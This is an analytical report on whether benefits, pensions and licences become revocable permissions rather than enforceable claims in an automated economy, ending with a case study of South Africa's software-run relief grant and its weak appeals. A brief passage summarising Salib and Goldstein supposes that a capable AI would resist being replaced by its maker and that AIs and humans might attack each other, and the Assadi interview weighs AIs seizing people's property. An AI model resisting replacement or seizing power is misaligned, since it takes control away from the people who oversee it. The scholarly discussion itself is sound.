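# Economic claims, revocable permissions and the right of appeal in an automated economy

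## What makes an economic entitlement a claim or a permission

An economic entitlement is a payment, a benefit or a form of access that a person expects to receive under some rule, such as a pension, unemployment pay, a taxi licence or an account on a platform that brings in work. An administrator, which may be an agency, a company or a piece of software, decides whether the person receives the money or keeps the access. Today most such entitlements exist alongside wages. In an automated economy, where AI and machines did most of the work that now earns wages and software administered most entitlements, many people would have little to live on besides their entitlements. It would then matter a great deal whether they held claims, which an outsider can enforce against the administrator, or permissions, which last only until the administrator withdraws them.

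Suppose a 68-year-old woman lives on a monthly payment that has arrived on the first of the month for six years. One month it does not arrive, and a message in her account reads "under review". Nothing in her life has changed. Whether she already had a claim to the money depends on the legal relationship between her and whoever pays her. Six years of punctual payment do not show that she did, because an administrator with no obligation to pay her could have paid just as punctually.

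### Four pairs of legal positions

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things and reasoned badly as a result. He replaced it with four pairs of legal positions. Each pair describes one relation between two people from each person's side, so neither position can exist without the other.

| One party has | The other party then has | Example |
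|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | A landowner has a claim that her neighbour keep off her land, and he has a duty to keep off. |
| a liberty (Hohfeld wrote "privilege") | a no-right | The landowner may walk on her own land, and the neighbour has no right that she stay away. |
| a power | a liability | Someone who receives an offer can accept it and so bind the person who made it. |
| an immunity | a disability | The neighbour cannot sell the landowner's land, so she is immune from him in that respect. |

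Claims and liberties concern what people must or may do, while powers and immunities concern who can change that. "Liability" here means that somebody else's choice can alter one's legal position, not that one owes money.

A liberty without a claim protects its holder less than it appears to, because it does not oblige anyone to let the holder exercise it. In one of Hohfeld's examples, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to stay out of his way. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and an owner who holds the dish so that he cannot reach it does not wrong him either. Much licensed access is a liberty of this kind.

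His treatment of offers comes closer to the woman's problem. A writes to B and offers to sell a piece of land for $10,000. B now has the power to bind them both by posting a letter of acceptance. If the land is worth $15,000, that power is worth about $5,000 to her. But A also has the power to revoke the offer before she accepts, and if he does, she loses that $5,000. If B had paid A to keep the offer open for a month, he could not revoke it during that month. On any day when A does nothing, B's position looks the same in both cases, which differ only in whether A can revoke the offer.

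The agency may well owe the woman this month's payment, which gives her a claim in Hohfeld's narrow sense. If the agency can end that duty whenever it likes, she also bears a liability, and her entitlement is a permission. If it cannot, she has an immunity, but she still needs an outsider who can make the agency pay. In this report, an entitlement is a claim when another party has a duty to honour it, cannot cancel it at will, and answers to an outsider who can enforce it. It is a permission when it lasts only until the party that granted it withdraws it. Revocation means any withdrawal, by a clerk or a program, including stopping a payment, suspending an account, freezing a balance or refusing an entitlement outright.

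An immunity always holds against a particular party. A landowner's neighbour cannot sell her land, but a sheriff with a court order can. Similarly, a pensioner can be immune from the pensions office but exposed to the legislature, which can amend the pension law. Almost no entitlement, including ordinary property, is safe from everyone, so the useful question is whether the party that owes the money can cancel the entitlement on its own authority.

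Some entitlements fall between a claim and a permission. Hohfeld placed the innkeeper between someone who has made an ordinary offer and someone who has sold an option. By law, a traveller who asks for a room and offers payment puts the innkeeper under a duty to receive him. The innkeeper can free himself by going out of business, but not by simply withdrawing the offer. A company that sold access to a service on those terms would give its customers much more than a permission, but no assurance that the service would survive.

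### Conditions, and three tests

Almost every entitlement has conditions, which are requirements that a person must meet for it to begin or continue. An entitlement can be conditional and still be irrevocable, as Hohfeld's discussion of escrow shows. In an escrow, the seller keeps title to the property until the buyer has performed certain acts. Meanwhile, the buyer has the power to take the title by performing those acts, and the seller cannot revoke that power.

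A pension that begins at 67 works in the same way. The legislature fixed the age in advance. A birth certificate shows whether someone has reached it, and if the pensions office gets the date wrong, a tribunal can check the same certificate and order payment. A benefit that continues "for as long as the agency considers the recipient cooperative" also has just one condition, but that condition is the agency's own opinion. The agency can make the recipient fail it by changing that opinion, and a tribunal could do little more than confirm the change.

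Three questions separate the two kinds of case, and they can be put to any entitlement:

1. Who sets the condition?
2. Who decides whether the person meets it?
3. Who can overrule that decision?

The legislature sets the terms of the state pension, the pensions office applies them, and a tribunal hears appeals. Suppose a company pays the woman instead, under terms that it wrote and may amend at any time. Its software flagged her account, and she can complain only to its help desk. Because the company fills all three roles, she holds a permission, even if the brochure called it a guaranteed income.

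An administrator that sets the condition can tighten it until a recipient fails, and one that makes the final decision on the facts can wrongly find that she has already failed. The answers also affect one another. If the terms let a company close any account for any reason, a tribunal is of little use because it can only certify that the company followed its terms. Even a carefully drafted statute offers little protection if nobody outside the agency can correct the agency's findings. Where the answers conflict, the power to overrule the administrator probably deserves the most weight, as long as it covers unreasonable conditions as well as mistakes of fact.

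These tests apply in the same way whether a human or a machine decides. A pension is still a claim when software checks the date of birth, as long as a tribunal can correct the software, but it becomes a permission if a caseworker has unreviewable discretion over it.

### Reich and the new property

Lawyers worried about revocable entitlements long before computers administered them. In *The New Property*, Charles Reich (1964) argued that the US government had become a major source of wealth, in forms that the holders did not own. These included pensions, welfare payments, public jobs, occupational licences, television channels, contracts and subsidies. In 1961, governments at all levels spent about $165 billion, while total personal income was about $416 billion. A New York taxi medallion, the permit to run a cab, cost $200 a year in payments to the city and could sell for over $20,000.

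Much of this wealth replaced private wealth instead of adding to it. A worker who is taxed to fund her old-age pension can no longer save that money for herself. A profession or a job often depended on a licence, and it could be worth more than a house, because someone with a secure job can buy another house.

Courts protected government licences and benefits far less than they protected land or savings. If a court classed a licence as a "right", the holder might get a hearing before the state took it away, but officials could revoke a "mere privilege" without notice. Judges often treated benefits as gifts that the government could stop giving, and they reasoned that a government free to refuse a benefit altogether must be free to attach any condition to it. Reich compared this to feudal tenure, in which a vassal held land subject to continuing obligations to a lord. His chief example was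 *Flemming v. Nestor*, a 1960 ruling that let Congress cut off the old-age benefits of a man whom the government had deported.

In Reich's account, property shifts the burden of proof. A person need not explain what she does with what she owns, and the state has to justify any interference, but in other matters she has to explain herself. Reich wanted something similar for benefits and licences, with stated reasons, a hearing, a record that a court could review, and an end to officials who act as "legislator, prosecutor, judge and jury" at once. That phrase comes close to the three tests.

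He also wanted limits on the conditions. One of his examples is a Seventh-day Adventist in South Carolina who turned down a job with Saturday work and lost her unemployment benefit, because the state required recipients to accept suitable employment. Nobody disputed the facts, but in 1963 the Supreme Court, an outside body, reversed the state's decision because the way the state applied the condition had in effect penalised her religion.

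Reich's last and boldest step was to argue that people should hold benefits of this kind as of right, with revocation only as a last resort. If public policy required revoking a benefit through no fault of the holder, he thought the state should perhaps pay compensation. He thought this protection was most urgently needed for unemployment pay, public assistance and old-age insurance, because people often need them due to forces beyond their control, and he listed technological change first among these forces. In a footnote he cited a committee that had just urged a guaranteed adequate income for every American, working or not, in response to the "cybernation revolution", a term then used for computer-driven automation.

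Reich's essay became the most cited article in the history of the Yale Law Journal, according to the Cato Institute, and the courts adopted part of what it proposed. *Constituting Security and Fairness* (Resnik, 2020) recounts how *Goldberg v. Kelly* required states to hold a hearing before they cut off welfare. *A New New Property*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that the essay transformed the law of procedure, but that people who depend on public assistance never got the security that landowners enjoy, and that procedural rights did little for people on low incomes. The three tests suggest one reason, which is that a hearing addresses whether the recipient meets the condition but leaves the legislature free to tighten the condition or shrink the programme.

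### Power that nobody uses

Reich was writing mostly about benefits that officials had taken away. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to officials having that power even if they never use it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), he describes domination as the condition of someone whose welfare depends on the decisions of others and who has no recourse against them. The usual example is a slave with a kindly master. The master leaves him alone but doesn't have to, so the slave must watch the master's moods and stay on his good side.

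If freedom meant only the absence of interference, this slave would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he got better at managing his master. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Republicanism* gives this as a reason to reject the definition. Under Pettit's alternative definition, people are free to the extent that nobody has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily. A benefit recipient who puts up with a rude caseworker because she is afraid to complain is in a milder version of the slave's position, even in a year when every payment arrives.

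In this argument, predictable power can still be arbitrary, because a slave who can predict his master perfectly still has a master. Some republicans hold that power stops being arbitrary when publicly known rules reliably control it, while others hold that the people subject to it must control it themselves. On either account, using software that treats like cases alike does not by itself stop power from being arbitrary, because the operator may still be free to rewrite the program.

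Some republicans favour an unconditional basic income because it leaves officials no discretion over who deserves help. But even an unconditional payment is a permission if an administrator can stop it at will.

An objection that goes back to William Paley in 1785, and still has several defenders, is that Pettit has only redescribed security against interference. If a payment stops wrongly once in a hundred thousand months, the recipient seems to lose very little by being unable to enforce it. Pettit replies that the risk can be reduced by making the master kinder or by limiting his power, and that a kinder master is still a master. This shows that being secure against interference differs from having no master, but not that unused power harms anyone. Someone who thinks that only actual or likely losses count can reasonably remain unconvinced.

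A critic of Pettit would judge an administrator by its error rate and so could approve of a revocable benefit with a good record, whereas Pettit could not. They would disagree less about a payment that has to last for decades. Governments, owners and software change, so a good record under the present management is weak evidence about the next, and even a critic who cares only about the likelihood of error has reason to want a check that outlasts both.

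### Review, appeal and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two ways in which managers find out that their organisation is getting worse. Customers or members may leave, which he called exit, and revenue falls. Or they may complain to the managers, to a higher authority, or to anyone who will listen, which he called voice.

A complaint to the administrator leads at best to internal review, in which the body that made the decision reconsiders it. Internal review can be quick and cheap, and it catches slips, but the reviewer will often have the same file, rules and employer as the person who decided. An external appeal goes to a body that the administrator does not control and that has the power to change the outcome. This excludes an ombud who can only make recommendations and a panel that the administrator can dissolve. Even a successful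 appeal may help only the person who brought it, whereas a system-wide remedy is a ruling that changes the rule or the software for everyone affected.

Exit, applied to entitlements, is the ability to leave an administrator and obtain the same thing elsewhere without undue hardship. Where people have it, a permission may do them little harm. If a video service cancels a subscription at will, the subscriber can join a rival the same evening. A pensioner has no rival pensions office to go to, and people who cannot leave have only voice, as Hirschman remarked in a passage that strategy+business' *Exit strategies* quotes. Exit also puts less pressure on a benefits administrator than on a firm, because a departing customer takes money away from the firm, while a recipient who drops out of a benefit scheme saves the administrator money.

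### How much "contestability" covers

Recent writers on automated decisions use "contestability" for a person's ability to fight a decision, but they disagree about how much the term should cover. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it narrowly as giving a person information she can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be reversed. They distinguish it from recourse, which helps her get a better decision next time, and from justification, which concerns whether the model should be used at all. A loan applicant who learns that another $5,000 of income would have brought approval has recourse, while a job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview had he been white has grounds to contest the decision. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to warrant a review.

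Alfrink and colleagues' 2023 definition includes the possibility of human intervention and protection against unjust or unaccountable systems generally. Huang and Grote reject it as too wide. Abiri also takes a broad view in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), asking for an accessible way to file a challenge, an impartial review within published time limits, and remedies that correct the outcome and, where needed, the rule behind it. For private companies, he would pair an internal appeals unit with an outside ombud, tribunal or regulator, and he insists that the company not control what the reviewers may hear.

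Huang and Grote have a sensible reason for their narrow definition. The information that justifies using a model on a whole population may be quite different from what one person needs to fight one decision, and a definition that covers both gives little guidance to the person writing the explanation. But the narrow definition leaves out too much for judging entitlements, and Huang and Grote acknowledge that contesting a decision also depends on legal guardrails. For example, the woman could learn that the software has her birth date wrong and find nobody with the power to correct it.

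Here, a decision is contestable if the affected person can understand it, challenge it and get it reversed in time for the reversal to matter. The definition includes timing because people spend income as it arrives. A tribunal that restores the woman's payment after nine months, with arrears, has upheld her claim in law. But if she lost her flat in the meantime because she could not pay the rent, she was not much better off than someone with a permission.

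## The argument that automation turns claims into permissions

Automation does not repeal a pension law. The 68-year-old woman could hold the same entitlement, under the same statute, before and after machines took over most paid work. Anyone who thinks that automation would still turn her claim into a permission has to explain how, and the fullest explanation comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their thesis is that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because they ran on human labour and thought. As AI replaces people in one role after another, they argue, that support falls away, without any coup or machine rebellion. For economic entitlements, the argument comes down to four premises:

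1. People's income shifts from wages to transfers, returns on capital and licensed access.
2. Those who pay no longer need the recipients' labour or taxes, and so lose a reason to honour the entitlements.
3. Automated administration makes revocation cheap, immediate and uniform, and it removes the officials who might have refused to carry it out.
4. The bodies that hear appeals come to depend on the same authority, or the same systems, as the administrator.

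If all four hold, entitlements last only at the administrator's discretion, whatever the statute says.

The loss of independent appeals would nearly establish the conclusion by itself, because an entitlement that no outsider can enforce is by definition a permission. The other premises explain why administrators might use their power and how many people it would affect. A payer's loss of interest establishes little without the other premises, because enforceable claims are meant to bind people who would rather not honor them. For example, a lease still binds a landlord who has since found a richer tenant.

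### Whether income is leaving wages

The shift away from wages is a forecast, and the American labour market of 2026 does not yet show it. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October and unemployment was 4.1%, according to econjared's *October Jobs Report*. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000 in early November, the lowest on record. Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 US job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026 to AI, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September alone.

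The clearest sign of change is in young workers' employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% a year earlier. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

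Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not attribute all of this to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and the result held when they also counted people outside the workforce who said they wanted a job. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a hospital lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment.

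Goldman's economists think the larger effects will come after 2027, and one of them estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. The share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerical work fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. If AI follows that pattern, low layoffs in a healthy economy are weak evidence of what will happen in the next recession. But this reading also makes the forecast hard to refute until a recession arrives.

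The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the wave is coming at all. In Lichtenberg's account, he compares work to a sandwich whose meat is shrinking while the bun grows, because people spend less time on the core task and more on checking and supervising. Earlier automation did leave people with plenty to do, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into more complex ones. An AI that could also do the checking and supervising would leave them no obvious work to move into. The two sides disagree about how capable AI will become, and payroll figures from 2026 cannot settle that.

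Employment is an imperfect measure because the premise concerns income. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60% for over a century. *Job market strengths and weaknesses in October 2026* (2026), a report from the activist outlet Fight Back! News, says workers' share of income is at its lowest since 1947, but it dates the steep part of the decline from 2000, long before generative AI. Many pensioners, disabled people and unemployed people already live mainly on transfers, so the rest of the argument applies to them now, regardless of the forecast.

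### Whether payers still need the people they pay

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep a government attentive to their interests. One is deliberate, through votes, protests and lawsuits. The other works without anyone intending it, because the government needs people to staff its offices, pay its taxes and fight its wars. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second influence has mattered more than the first, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

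If AI systems came to produce most output, a government could raise most of its revenue by taxing the profits they generated, and would then have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. Redistribution would solve the problem of lost income in the short run, but citizens would come to depend on the state just as they lost their economic leverage over it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) goes further and argues that elites who no longer depended on labour would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as part of a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and not as a prediction.

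The usual comparison is with oil states, which political scientists call rentier states because they draw much of their income from selling a resource and comparatively little from taxing residents. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax engage less with politics, and that the ruler can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, apply the comparison to governments that would depend on taxes from AI, and conclude that legislatures should pass such taxes early, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens.

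Norway and Alaska count against this argument, because oil money has not made either government indifferent to its residents. Norway uses its sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, to pay for public services, and Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and both places still need their residents to work, so they may show only that good institutions can survive a windfall. The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger of automation, since even the richest oil state has needed human police and soldiers, and a fully automated state might not. Kulveit and colleagues offer oil states only as an illustration, and a few examples on each side cannot settle the matter. A proper test would follow many countries before and after they found oil, and would separate the effect of the money from that of their existing institutions.

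Even where the comparison holds, it does not imply that payments will be small. A ruler who buys loyalty may pay generously for decades, but the recipients would still hold only permissions.

Trammell and Ho (2026) raise a more direct objection in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, where AGI means AI and robots able to do people's jobs. They point out that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. Taxpayers sustain these transfers by enforcing taxes on one another. If one rich citizen cheats, the others' taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay, and each of them goes along because he would face the same treatment if he refused. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop such an arrangement from lasting indefinitely.

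This shows that a payer need not profit from a recipient to keep paying. It is less clear how far the example applies to an automated economy. Most workers expect to grow old, and any of them could become disabled, so workers who vote for pensions are partly voting for their own future support. The owner of a thousand robots does not similarly expect to become poor. Pensioners also vote in countries whose governments still need most adults to work, and nobody has yet seen a welfare state without that need.

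Trammell and Ho concede that people might reasonably want a firmer guarantee. They note that, by the same logic, robot owners could settle into a habit in which each made an annual gift to everyone else as a condition of the others' cooperation. That habit could also last indefinitely, but a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on it. This leaves a more modest premise, that payers would lose one reason to pay but might keep others, and that recipients would have fewer ways to respond if those other reasons failed.

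### Owning capital instead of receiving payments

People might avoid depending on a payer by owning the machines, or shares in the companies that run them. Sceptics point to Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and dominated politics on the eve of industrialisation but became a minor force within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. Capital shifted from land to factories and railways, and newcomers took most of the gains. A landowner would have struggled to buy a share of the whole new economy, because many of the firms that came to matter did not yet exist. A modern index fund has the same weakness, since it tracks established companies. Shareholders also know much less about a business than its managers do, and they would know even less about one run by AI systems.

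Small losses of this kind compound. If the original owners keep a fraction *k* of their share each time the economy's capital turns over, they hold *k*ⁿ of their original share after *n* turnovers. If *k* is 0.99, they still have half of it after 69 turnovers, but if *k* is 0.5, they have less than 1% after seven. Their wealth need not fall with their share. If the economy doubles in size with each turnover, owners who lose half their share each time stay as rich as they were. Many heirs of the old nobility are still rich, and the sceptics accept that people could live better than ever while their share shrank towards nothing.

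The owners would lose economic power, and with it influence over the courts and legislatures that uphold their property rights. A woman who owned a ten-billionth of everything might live very well, but only as long as more powerful parties respected her ownership. Private capital would therefore protect her from a benefits agency, but she would still need someone to enforce her ownership.

Some writers hope that AI systems would respect human property if the law let them own property. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI systems. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and a capable system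 would have reason to resist. A peace treaty would not help, because if either side broke it, nobody would be left to sue.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, ordinary contracts might help. If AIs could make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, people could trade them computing power for, say, a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would leave both sides a little better off, and the expected value of all future bargains would exceed what either side could gain by destroying the other. The argument works only while people have something to offer in trade.

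Salib and Goldstein expect that people will be able to sell their labor for longer than many suppose, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research, and inspecting a building would take it an hour. A person who needs ten hours for the same inspection could charge just under $1,000, or almost $100 an hour, and the AI would still gain by hiring her. But if anyone can run another copy of the AI for $5 an hour, competition pushes the price of the inspection down to $5, and she earns 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage ensures that she can sell something, but she may earn too little to live on. How much she earns depends largely on how scarce computing power remains.

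Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, makes an argument that does not assume people have anything to sell. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaskans' property, which he values at about a trillion dollars, even though they have the votes to amend the constitution and could win a war. He answers that everyone else would then wonder who was next and would have less reason to work or invest. He cites the Bolsheviks' confiscations after 1917, when industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40%. He thinks AIs that owned property and relied on markets would have the same reason not to seize people's property.

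The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that AIs could take property only from those who no longer produce anything. People would lose theirs, and any AI with useful work to do could feel safe. Assadi replies that an AI that is useful now will later become obsolete. By the time newer models replaced it, it would have accumulated property, and it would regret having helped establish a rule that the useless forfeit theirs.

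That reply holds only if AI progress continues and older AIs expect to be replaced rather than upgraded. Assadi suggests that if AIs could keep upgrading themselves, perhaps people could too, but Filan thinks upgrades would be much easier for AIs, whose training data and inner workings are open to inspection. AIs might also adopt a rule that protects only AIs' property. Assadi doubts that such a rule would last, but legal systems denied property to slaves for centuries while other owners felt secure.

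Another version of the argument also covers transfers. If AI-run companies grew up under existing law, the taxes that funded a basic income would be a cost of doing business. Workers today pay for strangers' pensions because paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. A company that left to build its own economy in a desert would give up existing factories, power contracts and customers, and would fall behind rivals that stayed. This gives AI companies a reason to put up with moderate taxes, at least until leaving becomes cheap, but it gives the government no reason to keep collecting those taxes for people it no longer needs.

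That gap is serious for someone with no savings. Assadi's reasoning protects what people own, so it would protect a monthly payment only if AIs and courts treated the payment as property. Reich wanted welfare to be treated that way in 1964 and did not fully get it.

### Revocation by software

Suppose an agency wants to stop 100,000 payments. If a caseworker spends 20 minutes on each file, the job takes about 33,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 20 people. Some caseworkers will notice that a family plainly qualifies. One or two may decide that the instruction is unlawful and refuse to follow it, or call a journalist. A program can do the same job overnight after somebody changes a line of code.

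Kulveit and colleagues treat this human friction as a safeguard. Officials use their own judgement when they apply laws, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. AI would let a government put new rules into effect almost at once. If the government succeeded in controlling its AI systems, they would not build up their own power bases or defy orders out of personal conviction. A simple eligibility program cannot refuse an instruction, but a more capable AI might refuse an unlawful one if its developers had built it to do so and the agency could not switch that behaviour off.

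The same facts support the opposite case. Discretion lets a kind official spare a family, but it also lets a prejudiced one turn the family away, and the family cannot choose which official it gets. Software gives two identical files the same answer. Its errors can be easier to prove, because anyone with access to the program can run it again, and a single correction reaches everyone the error affected. Software can also restore payments as quickly as it stops them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list greater consistency and less corruption among the reasons governments will want AI, and they acknowledge that states seized property and revoked rights when people staffed every office.

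Officials, then, are an unreliable safeguard, and software would be an improvement for many recipients. But consistency helps only if the rule is sound. When a thousand caseworkers apply a faulty rule, the harm is uneven and some complaints come early, whereas software applies the rule to everyone on the same day. Consistency also does not restrain an agency that can rewrite the rule. The benefits of automation therefore depend heavily on whether someone outside the agency can stop a bad rule quickly.

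### Appeals that depend on the administrator

Kulveit and colleagues expect that outsider to weaken too. A court or an inquiry can question a human official, but an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for people to review, and reviewers may need more AI even to try. Oversight boards could keep their offices and legal powers but have little control over the AI systems carrying out policy. In a more extreme version, AI would also draft and interpret the laws, until citizens could not understand them without AI assistance.

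A tribunal can be dependent in several ways. It may draw its budget and members from the government whose decisions it reviews. It may have no records except the agency's. Or it may read the file with the same software that made the decision, in which case the two may share errors. All of these make the tribunal less useful to the person appealing, but none automatically gives the agency control over the tribunal. Judges, for example, have long been paid by the state and still order it to pay people.

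A reviewer does not always need to understand the system, either. A birth certificate settles the 68-year-old woman's age, whatever went wrong in the software. If the agency has to prove that a claimant is ineligible, it loses whenever it cannot explain its decision, so a complex system puts the agency at a disadvantage. The approach is weaker where no document can settle the question, as when software predicts that a claimant is likely to commit fraud. AI could also strengthen appeals, since a system that helps an agency analyse legal documents could help a claimant draft her case, as long as nobody could cut off her access to it.

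Kulveit and colleagues describe something that could happen to appeals but do not show that it is happening. This premise deserves the closest testing of the four, because an effective appeal would defeat the conclusion even if the other three were true.

### Which premises existing systems can test

The claims that income will shift away from wages and that payers will stop needing the people they pay are mainly forecasts. A recession may show how much work employers are ready to hand to AI, and the history of pensions and oil states gives some idea of how governments treat people whose labour they do not need. But no country has yet stopped needing the labour of most of its adults.

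Easy revocation and dependent appeals are matters of how administrators work, and investigators can look for both in schemes that already run on software. They can check how quickly a payment stopped, how many people a single change affected, and whether anyone with the authority to refuse reviewed the case first. They can also check whether the appeal body had its own evidence, whether it could restore the payments before the person ran out of money, and whether the agency then corrected the software for everyone else.

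Many of these schemes use simple rules, so they are better evidence of what administrators do when revocation is easy than of how a more capable AI would behave. They would still count against the argument if independent tribunals regularly overturned automated decisions in time and agencies changed their software in response, because recipients would then have kept their claims despite automation.

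## South Africa's relief grant, where appeals repeat the automated check

South Africa pays about eight million adults a monthly Social Relief of Distress grant of R370, roughly $23, and uses software to decide each month who gets it. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, at R350, for people aged 18 to 59 left without an income by the pandemic, and has extended it ever since. The grant doesn't cover the 14 basic foods whose prices are tracked by the news site Daily Maverick, which found that they cost R414.86 in June 2026. People qualify only if they have almost nothing else, so recipients already live without adequate wages and on a payment that somebody else can stop, as many more people will if the automation argument is right.

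### How the software decides

Twala (2025), the High Court judge who later ruled on the grant, described the checks in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) accepts applications for this grant only online, although people can apply for its other means-tested grants at its offices. Applicants must state on the form how they usually support themselves and how much money they received in the past month, including gifts. SASSA's software then searches for them in the records of the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the Home Affairs department. It also checks with their banks how much money came into their accounts that month, and refuses the grant if the total is above R624. If the bank and the databases disagree, the bank's figure prevails. SASSA repeats the bank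 check every month.

Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa, whose legal centre represented an outside party in the case, give an example in Daily Maverick of what the bank check misses. Suppose an unemployed man's aunt dies, eight relatives each send him R200 for the funeral, and he pays the whole R1,600 to the undertaker. His bank reports deposits of more than twice the threshold, and the software refuses him, whatever the money was for. If he receives nothing the next month, he qualifies again, but he has lost R370. Someone whose relatives have no bank accounts and use hers may fail the check month after month.

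It is hard to say how many people these checks turned away. According to Twala, applications fell from about 15.8 million in March 2022 to 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. SASSA approved about 69% of applicants in both months, so approvals fell almost entirely because fewer people applied. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes a fall from 16 million beneficiaries at the start to only 5.6 million by 2022 to the new digital process, but his first number seems to cover the grant's early stages as a whole, while the second is for a single month.

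New regulations took effect that April. They made applications online-only, made the bank check final and cut the income threshold from R595 to R350. SASSA approved 5.3 million fewer people within a month, though the totals don't show how much each change contributed. In June, the Black Sash, a civil society organisation, went to court over the lower threshold, and the government settled and raised it to R624 in August. By March 2023, SASSA was approving 8.3 million of the 14 million people who applied. Daily Maverick put the number approved at about nine million in mid-2026.

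### An appeal without new evidence

The man with the funeral money has 90 days to appeal, again only online, to a tribunal whose members the Minister of Social Development appoints. The regulations describe the tribunal as independent, but they forbid him to submit any evidence that he did not give SASSA when he applied, and the application form gave him nowhere to upload an undertaker's invoice. The tribunal therefore has the same form, database records and bank total that SASSA had. It might notice that SASSA had misapplied its own rule, but it cannot learn that the R1,600 was for a funeral, so the appeal works much like an internal review, whoever the tribunal's members are.

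The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules in 2023. Twala agreed with them that the appeal was too narrow and should be a complete rehearing with new evidence. He recorded that the state had conceded this, although Kelle Howson, a researcher at the IEJ, told Daily Maverick that only the Treasury had. Twala also doubted that a better appeal would be enough, because applicants would have to go without the money while they waited.

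Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that at the later appeal hearing the two organisations cited a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. The High Court had made no finding on either figure. The 33% figure is close to an estimate the organisations had put before Twala, taken from a 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit. Its researchers had learned from officials that the unemployment data was more than one to two years old. Since South Africans often move in and out of work, they inferred that the checks were rejecting about 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The estimate predates the 2022 rules, and the researchers based it on the age of the data rather than a count of people wrongly refused.

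A 99% rejection rate alone is weak evidence that appeals fail to correct errors, because most appeals would also fail if the original decisions were accurate. But if errors are anywhere near as common as the organisations say, an appeals process that could correct them should uphold more than 1% of appeals.

### Barriers that keep spending down

Twala's most serious finding was that the state was keeping eligible people off the grant to save money. The government knew that about 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, but it budgeted for 10.5 million. The regulations also limited payments to what Parliament had set aside for the year, so approved recipients could have lost their payments if the money ran out. The money never ran out, and Twala concluded that this was because the online form, the checks and an over-broad reading of "income" kept eligible people out. He accepted that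 a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, but held that the state may not use them to pay fewer eligible people.

Daily Maverick quotes the judgment as finding that officials "have been able to remain within budget by reducing the uptake". The quote comes from Twala's summary of the applicants' argument, but his own findings are much the same.

Low uptake also influenced later budgets, because each eligible person who gave up on the form or failed the bank check made the grant look less needed than it was. The Treasury cut the grant's allocation from R44 billion to R36 billion for 2023/24 and then to R33.6 billion, which the applicants said would cover only eight million people. Howson says the Treasury fixed the budget first and the barriers came afterwards.

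The evidence that the barriers had this effect is stronger than the evidence that officials intended it. Twala blurs the two, as when he writes that the "ulterior purpose" of the online form "has the result of reducing the uptake". The applicants said that the social development department had openly admitted the aim, while the state insisted that it wanted only to exclude people who did not qualify. The difference matters for the remedy because officials can fix an inaccurate check, but if the check is being used to limit spending, they will need another way to refuse people once it is gone.

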